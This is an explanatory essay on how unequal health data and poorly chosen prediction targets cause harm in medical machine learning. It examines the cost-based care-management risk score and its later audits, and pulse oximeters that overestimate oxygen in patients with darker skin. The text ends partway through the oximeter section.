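# Unequal health data as a cause of harm in medical machine learning

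## The argument and the ways inequality enters health data

Medical machine learning software learns patterns from past patients' records and applies them to new patients. Hospitals use it to read scans, identify patients who may deteriorate and select people for extra care. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices, according to a study that HealthDay (2026) reported. Some of this software works less well for some groups. In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, a review of the field, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) cite work in which leading clinical prediction models did worse for women, ethnic and racial minorities and people on public insurance.

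Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the cause arises before anyone trains a model. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Healthsheet*, a Google Research paper that proposes a standard questionnaire for documenting health datasets, that many of the ethical issues "stem from structural inequalities underlying the way we collect, use, and handle data". A structural inequality is a lasting difference between groups that comes from how institutions work, such as who has insurance, which hospitals people can reach and which diseases attract research money. It doesn't require anyone involved to be prejudiced. For example, a clinic with fair staff will still hold few records of uninsured people if uninsured people seldom come.

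Research funding is one example. Cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease are inherited illnesses that are about equally serious, but cystic fibrosis is more common in white people and sickle cell disease in Black people. Chen and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health spещds 3.4 times more per affected person on cystic fibrosis than on sickle cell disease. The extra money pays for more studies, which produce more data for later models to learn from.

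Plenty of evidence shows that health data are unequal. It is harder to show that this inequality harms patients through a model, because that requires tracing it from the dataset to the model's errors, and from those errors to a person's care.

### From records to a working model

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of its patients will develop heart failure. Its developers start with old records, usually electronic health records, which are the digital clinical histories kept by a hospital or practice. They attach a label to each record, which is the answer the model should learn to predict, in this case whether the patient went on to develop heart failure. The true answer is often hard to get, so developers may use a proxy label, something easier to record that stands in for it, such as a billing code. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit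 the labels in these training data as closely as possible. The developers test the model on records they held back. If they are satisfied with the results, the hospital connects the model to its live systems and decides how to act on the scores, for example by having a nurse call every patient who scores above 20%.

The labels are the algorithm's only information about the correct answers. If they are wrong in a consistent way, testing usually won't reveal the error, because the records held back for testing have the same wrong labels.

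Two measures of quality come up often. The first, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For example, a model might give scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three patients who developed heart failure, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two who did not. Pairing each patient in the first group with each in the second gives six pairs. The model ranks five correctly and one incorrectly (0.3 against 0.5), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

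Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed outcomes. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of heart failure and about 20 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 35 do, its estimate is too low. A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUC, or the reverse. If all five scores in the example above were halved, the AUC would still be 0.83, even though every stated risk would be half as large. *FoMoH* (2025) found a сase of this in practice when it compared older methods with foundation models for health records. Foundation models are large models that learn general patterns from many records before developers adapt them to one task. The best foundation models ranked patients better than the older methods did, but their risk estimates were less reliable when labelled examples were few.

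Both measures can also hide a model's errors in a particular group. Suppose the 100 patients given a 20% risk are 80 people from group A, of whom 12 fall ill, and 20 from group B, of whom 8 do. In total 20 patients fall ill, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but the true rate is 15% in group A and 40% in group B. Real scores have similar errors. Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues report in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (2026) that a standard American equation for ten-year heart disease risk gave a third of Black adults estimates below 70% or above 250% of those for white adults with matching risk profiles.

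### Five points of entry

Inequality can enter health data through who reaches care and ends up in the sample, what clinicians measure and which tools they use, who gets tested, the choice of label, and what people later do to the records.

Inequality first enters health data through access to care. MIMIC-III, one of the most widely used public datasets of hospital records, covers intensive care patients at a single Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, whose patients are largely white. Outside hospitals, the data also depend on whether a patient's provider keeps electronic records. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider with an electronic record system. A patient without such a provider can see a doctor regularly and still leave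 no record for a model to learn from. A group is under-represented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the people on whom a hospital will use the model.

Measurement bias arises when an instrument or procedure errs more, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Questionnaires and rating scales count as instruments too. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that the most common disability scale for multiple sclerosis goes back to men whom the US Army hospitalised with the disease during the Second World War, although multiple sclerosis is more common in women. That history is a reason to check the scale on women, but it doesn't prove that the scale misjudges them. Clinical records also often leave out the menstrual cycle, and some data fields are ambiguous. One of the 21 experts whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed complained of having to ask data providers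 whether "sex" meant sex at birth or gender.

Health data depend partly on decisions about whom to test and treat. A blood result exists only if a clinician ordered the test, so the pattern of missing values (missingness) partly reflects which patients clinicians worried about. Some labels, called selective labels, exist only for patients whom someone chose to test or treat. These decisions can differ between groups with the same illness. *Women receive less active medical treatment than men* (Sandle, 2026) describes a review led by the University of St Andrews, which found that doctors persistently offered different treatment to women and men with comparable conditions. A model trained on such records to recommend treatment would learn the lower treatment rate for women as if it were correct.

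The label itself is often a matter of judgement. Another interviewee pointed out that a dataset may define a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, and thought that the subjectivity in such definitions leaves out women and ethnic minorities. Women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and can get care later as a result, so a label taken from phrases in doctors' notes may be less accurate for them. Providers enter diagnosis codes for billing, and Chen and colleagues cite studies of facilities with incentives to report too few or too many. Developers may also predict future cost as a stand-in for future illness, as the developers of a well-known care-management score did.

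Inequality can also enter health data after the records are complete. To protect privacy, the US Centers for Disease Control withhold the number of deaths from a given disease in any county that had fewer than ten. This removes little information about common causes of death. But the maternal death rate was 21.5 per 100,000 live births in 2014, more than double the rate in 2000, and even at that rate a county would need about 46,500 births to expect ten deaths. Almost every county has fewer births than that in a year. Although the rule treats all diseases alike, it therefore removes most of the local detail on maternal deaths, a risk that only pregnant women and new mothers face.

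### What the type of data loses, and what follows the patient

Chen and colleagues sort the gaps another way, distinguishing losses specific to a type of data, which would occur whoever the patients were, from losses specific to a population, which tend to recur across types of data.

Randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance, give the best evidence that a treatment works, but they have strict entry criteria. One study estimated that 94% of adult asthmatics would not have been eligible for the trials that doctors had relied on to define asthma treatment. A model built on those trials would learn only from patients like the eligible 6%. The treatments may also work for the rest, but the trials could not have shown whether they do. Researchers have methods for applying trial results to other populations, but these often require strong assumptions or data that nobody has.

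Health records leave out people without access to care, as at the Boston hospital. Insurance claims, disease registries and linked surveys cover more people, but fewer people from sexual, ethnic and linguistic minorities take part in them. Social media posts, which some public health researchers use, leave out everyone without internet access, and routine data cleaning removes more people. In one project, the researchers began with 7.6 billion tweets. Keeping only tweets from users they could place in a US county left 1.78 billion, keeping only those in English left 1.64 billion, and dropping users with fewer than 30 posts left 1.53 billion. The language filter removed relatively few tweets, but all of them were in other languages.

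The losses that follow populations have varied causes:

- In poorer countries the records may not exist. In 2001 the World Health Organization found that 9 of its 46 member states in sub-Saharan Africa could supply death statistics for a global assessment, and coverage in these countries was often below 60%.
- Transgender people are hard to find in health data because records usually hold documented sex and no gender identity, and many fear for their safety if they disclose it. The United States had no sizeable dataset on them until a survey of 28,000 respondents in 2016.
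- Undocumented migrants may stay away from care. Autism diagnoses among Hispanic children in California fell after aggressive federal policies that required hospitals to verify citizenship. The fall in diagnoses presumably reflects families who avoided the clinics, and a model trained on those years would learn that autism is rarer in these children than it is.
- Pregnant women are numerous and in frequent contact with hospitals, but their deaths are few enough in any one place for privacy rules to hide them.

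The distinction affects whether gaps in the data can be repaired. A developer can sometimes make up for the narrowness of trials by adding health records. But a family that avoids hospitals is missing from the hospital's records, the insurer's claims and the disease registry, so combining the three still leaves it out.

### Where the data come from

Counts of where medical AI gets its data differ widely, mainly because they count different things.

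Competitions set many of the standard tasks in medical imaging, and researchers reuse their datasets for years. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Data from the United States appeared in 70% of tasks, from China in 16% and from Germany in 13% (a task can count for several countries). South America appeared in 1.3% and Africa in 1.0%. The median task used data from one medical centre. Public collections of abdominal CT scans rely less on the United States but are hardly more diverse geographically. About 75% come from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026).

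Published clinical models have a different geographic mix. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) covered about 390 of them and found that 32% came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, 22% from the European Union and 18% from the United States. No African country is listed separately. Only 16% of the models used openly accessible registries, whereas competitions depend on data that a hospital has agreed to release, which may explain much of the difference. 84% of the studies gave no breakdown by ethnicity, so for most of these models an outsider cannot tell whether a group is missing.

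Data from a single hospital can also end up in several models. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) notes that the published descriptions of three medical imaging models, MedGemma, RAD-DINO and TorchXRayVision, all list the same chest X-ray collection among their training data. The collection comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that also supplied the data for MIMIC-III. Anyone who builds on one of these models relies partly on data from that hospital's patients, whether or not they know it.

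The figures usually cited for the United States are now dated. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, three Stanford researchers, examined papers from 2015 to 2019 that trained deep-learning models for diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) reported that, among the US studies where the researchers could establish the patients' origin, 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York. Thirty-four states contributed no patients. The researchers asked whether the models were valid in those states, but did not find that the models had harmed anyone there.

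Genetics has the most lopsided figures. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants associated with a disease. As of mid-2025, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of participants in such studies, according to Pomales-Matos and colleagues, though someone who took part in several studies may be counted more than once. Older figures from a monitor at the University of Oxford were 89.31% in March 2020 and 95.67% at some later date, so the share has moved up and down without clear improvement. But *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026) found that the proportion of studies with more than 10% of participants from non-European backgrounds rose from 23.2% before 2017 to 35.1% by the end of 2024. Both findings can be true if participants in the largest studies are still mostly of European ancestry.

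The imbalance is visible in the accuracy of polygenic risk scores. A polygenic risk score adds up many small genetic effects, with weights taken from these same studies, to estimate a person's risk. Pomales-Matos and colleagues describe a 2024 evaluation of such scores for cardiovascular disease, in which the AUC was 0.77 for White Europeans, 0.74 for South Asians and 0.66 for people of African ancestry. The margins of error for the European and African groups do not overlap. Sampling may not account for the whole gap, because accuracy also varies between groups with the same ancestry label, depending on how researchers recruited them and on their surroundings.

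In *Health data poverty*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave the name "health data poverty" to the inability of individuals, groups or populations to benefit from a discovery or innovation because data that adequately represent them are scarce. The definition concerns representativeness, so a country can have a great many records and still contain groups in data poverty. Its main focus is lost benefit, though the paper adds more cautiously that data-driven tools might even cause harm. Lost benefit can mean that no tool is developed at all. HDR UK's *Experts warn of risk of 'data poverty'* explains that, for some conditions common in poorer countries, the shortage of suitable images makes it less likely that any company will develop a product. Audits of existing software would not detect this loss.

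### Harm, and two rival explanations

Where a tool does exist, the most obvious harm is a missed or late diagnosis, when the model gives a sick person a low score and nobody looks further. In other cases the score controls access to something, such as a place in a care programme, and an error means the patient goes without it. A milder and probably more common harm occurs when a model helps everyone but helps one group less.

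Chen, Li and Lin (2026) offer some evidence of that last kind in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*. They reviewed 171 studies of models in clinical use, none from a low-income country. The software was more accurate than clinicians (82.9% against 77.3%) when tested in the country or city where its developers had built it. When tested elsewhere, it scored 74.1% against the clinicians' 76.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The two sets of studies covered different tasks and patients, so the drop is a rough indication at best. It also suggests that the software lost its advantage over clinicians, more than that it caused active damage.

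Direct evidence of injury is rare because hardly anyone looks for it. The study that HealthDay reported found that three of the 1,357 devices the FDA had authorised had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. Most claims that models harm patients are therefore inferences from the models' error rates.

Some argue that harm comes chiefly from the objective, meaning what developers train the model to predict or optimise, rather than from the data. Chen and colleagues recount a well-known example. Hospitals gave aggressive treatment to pneumonia patients who also had asthma, and these patients survived more often than others. Models trained on the records therefore associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would endanger asthmatics. This error could arise even if asthmatics were well represented in the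 data and accurately measured. Adding records of a thousand more asthmatics treated in the same way would only have strengthened the association. The developers needed to predict who would die without extra care, but they trained the models to predict who died given the care they received.

Others emphasize deployment, including which hospital uses the model, on which patients, and what staff do with the score. A model can work well where its developers built it but fail in a hospital with different patients and practices. GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026) describes a *Lancet Digital Health* editorial that lists both biased training data and the context of use as problems hospitals must address. Chen and colleagues also attribute harm to several causes. Their review covers five stages, from the choice of research problem to the period after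 deployment, and data collection is only one of them.

Defenders of the data-first argument can fairly reply that developers cannot make some choices without the data. *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025) argues that nobody can expect a tool to work well for people who are grossly under-represented in its training set, however well its developers choose the target. It is also unclear whether to blame the objective or the data when developers choose a worse label because the better one was never recorded for poor patients.

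The remedy depends on the cause. If unequal data cause the harm, someone has to collect new records or fix the instruments, which is slow and expensive. If the objective causes it, developers can change the label and retrain on the records they already have. If deployment causes it, a hospital can test the model on its own patients before using it. The cases that follow, from risk scores to chest X-rays, test both views. The most informative are those in which someone changed only the data or only the objective, then measured the gap between groups again.

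## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, places are limited, and health systems rely on commercial software to help fill them. By industry estimates from 2019, health systems applied such software to roughly 200 million people a year.

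In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these products. Outsiders can seldom examine commercial software in detail, but these researchers had the product's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records. The paper doesn't name the product, but Government Technology identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro.

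A health system would ideally give places to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe the same patient with and without the extra care, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and developers build software to predict need. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's primary care doctor received it with some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

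### The test at one hospital

The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. All of them had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

The researchers tested calibration by group. If R is the score and Y is some later outcome, the score is unbiased for that outcome when

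E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where E means the average. In other words, Black and White patients with the same score should have the same outcome on average. The answer depends on what Y is, so the researchers ran the test for both illness and cost.

The score failed the test for illness because, among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions is a crude measure, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients' blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than that of White patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Other studies link differences of that size to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively, though the researchers did not count deaths themselves.

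Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, yearly costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A hospital that checked only whether the score predicted spending would have found little wrong with it.

To estimate how many places the gap in illness affected, the researchers simulated a score without it. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what better software would do, because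 the swaps relied on illness recorded in the same year the score was supposed to predict. Models the researchers later trained on illness raised the Black share by much less.

The study also did not measure what happened to patients who missed out on a place. How much they lost depends on how well the programmes work, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials in which care management greatly reduced emergency visits and hospital stays, and others, including a well-known trial of the Camden Coalition's programme, in which it did not.

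### How lower spending led to lower scores

The first step was unequal access to care. Even with insurance, poorer patients may live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or children. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of their patients, or patients' distrust of the health system. One trial randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider, and those with a Black provider took up significantly more of the preventive care they were offered. Obermeyer and colleagues did not estimate how much each of these factors contributed at their hospital.

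As a result, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. The system spent less on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if they got treatment later. A simple comparison of averages would have hidden this, because Black patients in the sample cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

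The developers then used cost as the label. They trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. They left out race, but this could not remove the difference in access because past costs and treatments already reflected it.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four would both cost $6,000. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

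Cost was a defensible proxy label. Sicker people cost more on average, claims data record spending well, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A written description of the training data would therefore have disclosed the use of cost as a label, which buyers could already find out. The racial gap became visible only when researchers linked the scores to health records and compared patients by race.

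### Changing only the label

The researchers next trained three models of their own in the same way, each with a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

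| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences were modest. A developer who looked only at the first three columns of figures could reasonably have chosen any of the labels. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. The patients selected on illness also accounted for less of total spending, 12.1% instead of 16.5%, so an insurer mainly interested in savings might object to selecting patients that way.

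Doctors made the final decision for many patients, so they could have corrected the score, but there is little sign that they did. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have produced 26.9%.

After this analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then built a version that kept the same sample, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, which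 is strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the gap.

### The 2026 re-audit

The hospital's records are confidential, so the researchers released synthetic data, which are artificial patient records generated by software to reproduce statistical patterns in the real ones. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 48,784 patient-years of this data to look for errors that an overall average would hide.

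The team first converted the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, keeping patients in the same order. This was the team's own interpretation, since hospitals had used the score only to rank patients. They then used a random forest to sort the records into "pockets" of patients who were similar in the characteristics that predict illness. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts patients through a series of questions. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees put them in the same final group. The forest did not use race or sex, and the team tested the pockets on records that had not been used to form them.

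Overall, the converted score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient-year, close to the 1.36 in the records, but it was wrong in all five groups. In the group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which held a third of patient-years, it predicted 0.78 conditions too few. In the four healthier groups, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many. A second grouping isolated the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, where the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the records showed 7.7.

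The score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.65 conditions more than White patients'. Modenesi and colleagues found two reasons for this gap. Black patients were concentrated among the sickest patients, for whom the score was too low regardless of race, and the score was further off for Black patients than for similar White patients. The pocket with high blood pressure held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. Within that pocket, the score still underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients' (margin of error 0.31 to 0.92).

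A rough calculation from these figures, treating the four healthier pockets as one, suggests that concentration alone would produce a gap of about 0.2 conditions. Most of the 0.65 would then come from differences between similar patients. A hospital could address the concentration by raising the scores of all very sick patients, but the gap between similar patients would remain and would need a different label or some other correction.

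The team also compared two simple models that differed only in their label. The racial gap was 0.47 conditions larger with cost as the label than with illness. The illness model still had a small overall gap of 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error that a check on race alone would have missed.

Synthetic data can test whether an audit method finds a known problem, and they let anyone repeat the analysis without access to private records. But they contain only the patterns the generating software captured, and those may be distorted in small groups such as the sickest Black patients. The software also didn't keep each patient's successive years together, so the margins of error describe the artificial records and leave out uncertainty about the original patients. The figures of 0.78 and 0.61 are therefore not reliable estimates for the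 hospital, let alone for a product on sale in 2026. The direction of the racial gap is more certain, because the 2019 study found it in real patients.

Both studies also measured illness from patients' records, which usually omit conditions that nobody tested for. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than either study found.

### Testing whether a score measures what it should

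Two recent methods try to catch a misleading label, which ordinary testing misses, before a hospital uses the model.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test that compares how well a score predicts different outcomes. The user lists one or more acceptable outcomes and one the score should not predict. The test recalibrates the score for each outcome and computes the average prediction error, or loss. The score passes only if its loss on the unacceptable outcome is clearly larger than its loss on every acceptable one. Failure is inconclusive, but it gives developers a reason to reconsider what they are trying to predict. In a university admissions example, a model passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but not when it was race.

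The test's result depends heavily on which outcome the user rules out. In the 2019 sample, the average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients. These averages are so close that a test with race as the ruled-out outcome would probably have passed the score. Ruling out high cost might have worked better, but someone would already have had to suspect that cost was the problem. Cost is also an awkward outcome to rule out because the programme is partly meant to reduce it.

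A method called AEquity depends less on suspecting a problem in advance. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, use it to estimate how many records a model needs to learn the patterns in each group. If the estimates differ greatly between Black and White patients with the same label, the label may be identifying different kinds of patients in each group. With 1,024 patients and the labels from the 2019 study, the estimates for high-risk patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not detectably differ when it was chronic conditions. The team already knew which label was better in this case, and the method can't detect a label that is equally misleading for both groups.

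Gulamali and colleagues distinguish between two problems. A model may be less accurate for one group, in which case collecting more data from that group may help. If the model is equally accurate for both groups but the label means something different in each, as with the care-management score, developers need another label.

### A design mistake or unequal care?

This case fits poorly with the view that unequal data cause the harm. Under-representation was not the problem, because the score already predicted Black patients' costs about as well as White patients', and adding another 100,000 Black patients would have given it more examples of the same low spending. Fixing the score also required no new patients. On this reading, the developers made a design mistake by choosing a bad target from several possible ones. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*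 similarly described the problem as reliance on a faulty metric.

Others reply that cost was a bad target only because care was unequal. If equally sick patients had received equal care, the cost label would not have produced this racial gap. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary published alongside the study, Benjamin (2019) imagined such software assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman treated for cancer in 1951. In the story, the hospital sends her home because the software predicts that her care will cost little, and her health then deteriorates. More generally, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats biased labels as a data problem distinct from under-representation, because labels record existing social disparities.

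Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, develop this reply using an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give exactly one A, and Mary gets it. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful final doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students could have done so and only one could get the A. The explanation also has to include the teacher's rule. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that analyzing the algorithm alone would likewise show that cost affected its output, but not why equally sick Black patients cost less. Explaining that requires looking at the history of access to care.

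Smart and Kasirzadeh are right about the explanation, but Obermeyer and colleagues didn't need to explain why spending differed to find the gap. They found it by comparing scores with health records. Smart and Kasirzadeh also describe the choice of cost as a misunderstanding of how cost relates to need, which is close to calling it a design mistake.

The two explanations are compatible, because the racial gap depended on both unequal spending and the use of spending as a label for need. The disagreement is partly about what counts as data. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their solution as changing "the data we feed the algorithm", by which they mean its labels. If data include labels, the case supports the claim that unequal health data can cause harm. It does not support the narrower claim that the harm comes from having too few Black patients in the sample.

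The design explanation seems more useful for deciding what to do, because the developers could change the label but could not equalise access to health care. Changing the label removed most of the gap. This worked because the diagnoses were already in the data, and developers don't have that option where nobody has recorded a better label. Patients who enter the programme because of a better score may still get less care elsewhere.

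### What such scores predict in 2026

Two senior New York State regulators responded quickly to the study. In a letter of 25 October 2019, they called on UnitedHealth Group to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to develop the revised score further and include it in a future version. Their paper describes this as a goal, so it doesn't show that hospitals ever received the revised score.

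Another company that sells risk scores, the actuarial firm Milliman, responded by analysing its models for racial bias using records of Medicare patients. It attributed the concern about bias to the way some algorithms use past experience to predict future costs.

But cost prediction is still in use. In *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, Patel, Baum and Basu (2024) included cost among the outcomes predicted by new risk models for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Sheth and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Medicaid care-management programmes typically choose patients with scores that predict either future cost or future emergency and hospital use. They don't separate the two, so it is unclear how many programmes still rely on cost.

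Predicting hospital use is probably better than predicting total cost, but it isn't the same as predicting illness. In the 2019 experiments, when the label was based on emergency and hospital costs, the high-risk group was 21.0% Black, about midway between the shares for total cost and for chronic conditions.

Sheth and colleagues tested a different approach, which does not assume that the highest-risk patients benefit most from care management. One group of clinics in Washington State kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Another switched to ranking them by how much the programme was expected to reduce that risk. Across 9,266 patients, the switch was associated with 92.4 fewer of these visits and stays per 1,000 patient-months, with similar effects across racial and ethnic groups. The clinics were not assigned at random, and several of the researchers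 work for Waymark, the company that provided the care management. The outcome was still a count of visits and stays, so a sick patient who stayed away from the hospital would have counted as a success.

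## Pulse oximeters that misread darker skin

A pulse oximeter can put a wrong number into the medical record itself, unlike the care-management score, whose developers chose a poor label but had accurate cost records. The device, usually a fingertip clip, estimates the blood's oxygen level without a blood draw. Nurses use it to decide who needs extra oxygen, and hospital software uses its readings to estimate which patients are getting worse. At the same true oxygen level, many oximeters read slightly higher in people with darker skin, so they miss more cases of dangerously low oxygen in these patients.

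### From light to a percentage

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of it that has oxygen attached. An oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light and less infrared than haemoglobin with oxygen, so the relative amounts of red and infrared light that pass through the finger depend on the saturation.

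Skin, bone and veins absorb light too. To single out the arteries, the device uses the pulse, because each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger and briefly dims the light that gets through. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then compares the results:

R = (AC red / DC red) ÷ (AC infrared / DC infrared).

R rises as saturation falls. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.8 gives 90%.

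Skin pigment has some effect on the reading, although in theory it should cancel out because it dims the pulsing and steady parts by the same fraction. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes experiments on live pigs in which pigment made red-light absorption less sensitive to changes in oxygen. If saturation falls and the red signal responds too weakly, R rises too little and the reading stays too high. In the formula above, an R of 0.72 where 0.8 would be correct gives 92% instead of 90%.

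Tissue also scatters light, so manufacturers cannot work out the relation between R and saturation from physics alone. They measure it on healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff sample their arterial blood, and store the resulting curve in the device. A curve measured mostly on light-skinned volunteers will fit light skin best, and manufacturers calibrated early oximeters on groups with little racial diversity.

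Tests of the finished device can also be small. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current international standard requires observations from only ten people and has no requirements on skin tone. Healthy volunteers also tend to have good circulation. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* acknowledges that results from healthy volunteers don't show how accurate the device is for patients with poor blood flow to the fingers.

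### Low oxygen that the device missed

The problem drew wide attention in 2020, when researchers compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each reading. They had 10,789 pairs from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients at the University of Michigan Hospital, and 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients in intensive care at 178 hospitals. They looked for cases where the oximeter read 92 to 96%, which seems acceptable, but the blood sample showed a saturation below 88%.

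In Michigan, this happened in 88 of 749 measurements in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in White patients (3.6%). In the larger group, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the severity of cardiovascular illness barely changed them. The study relied on recorded race, which is a rough guide to skin colour, and all the patients were ill enough for someone to order an arterial blood test.

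Missing low oxygen matters most when treatment depends on it, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022, Fawzy and colleagues studied patients at five hospitals and found that overestimated readings delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for COVID-19 drugs. They had paired readings for 1,216 patients, according to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, and used a statistical model to estimate true saturation. The delay was therefore partly a calculation. The average overestimate, relative to White patients, was 1.2 percentage points for Black patients and 1.1 for Hispanic patients. (A commentary, *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, presents these figures as shares of patients, which is a mistake.)

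Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, replaced the estimates with measured arterial saturation from a network of 186 American hospitals. Their treatment analysis covered 8,635 patients whose oximeter readings on admission were at least 94% without extra oxygen. A patient had an unrecognised need for treatment if the first blood sample showed less than 94% while the oximeter showed 94% or more. Compared with White patients, the odds of an unrecognised need were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients.

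Patients with an unrecognised need received treatment after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose low oxygen the device had detected. The difference looked larger among Black patients (9.5 hours compared with 7.4) than among White patients (7.1 compared with 7.2), but this could have been due to chance. So the clearest racial difference was in how often the device misread patients.

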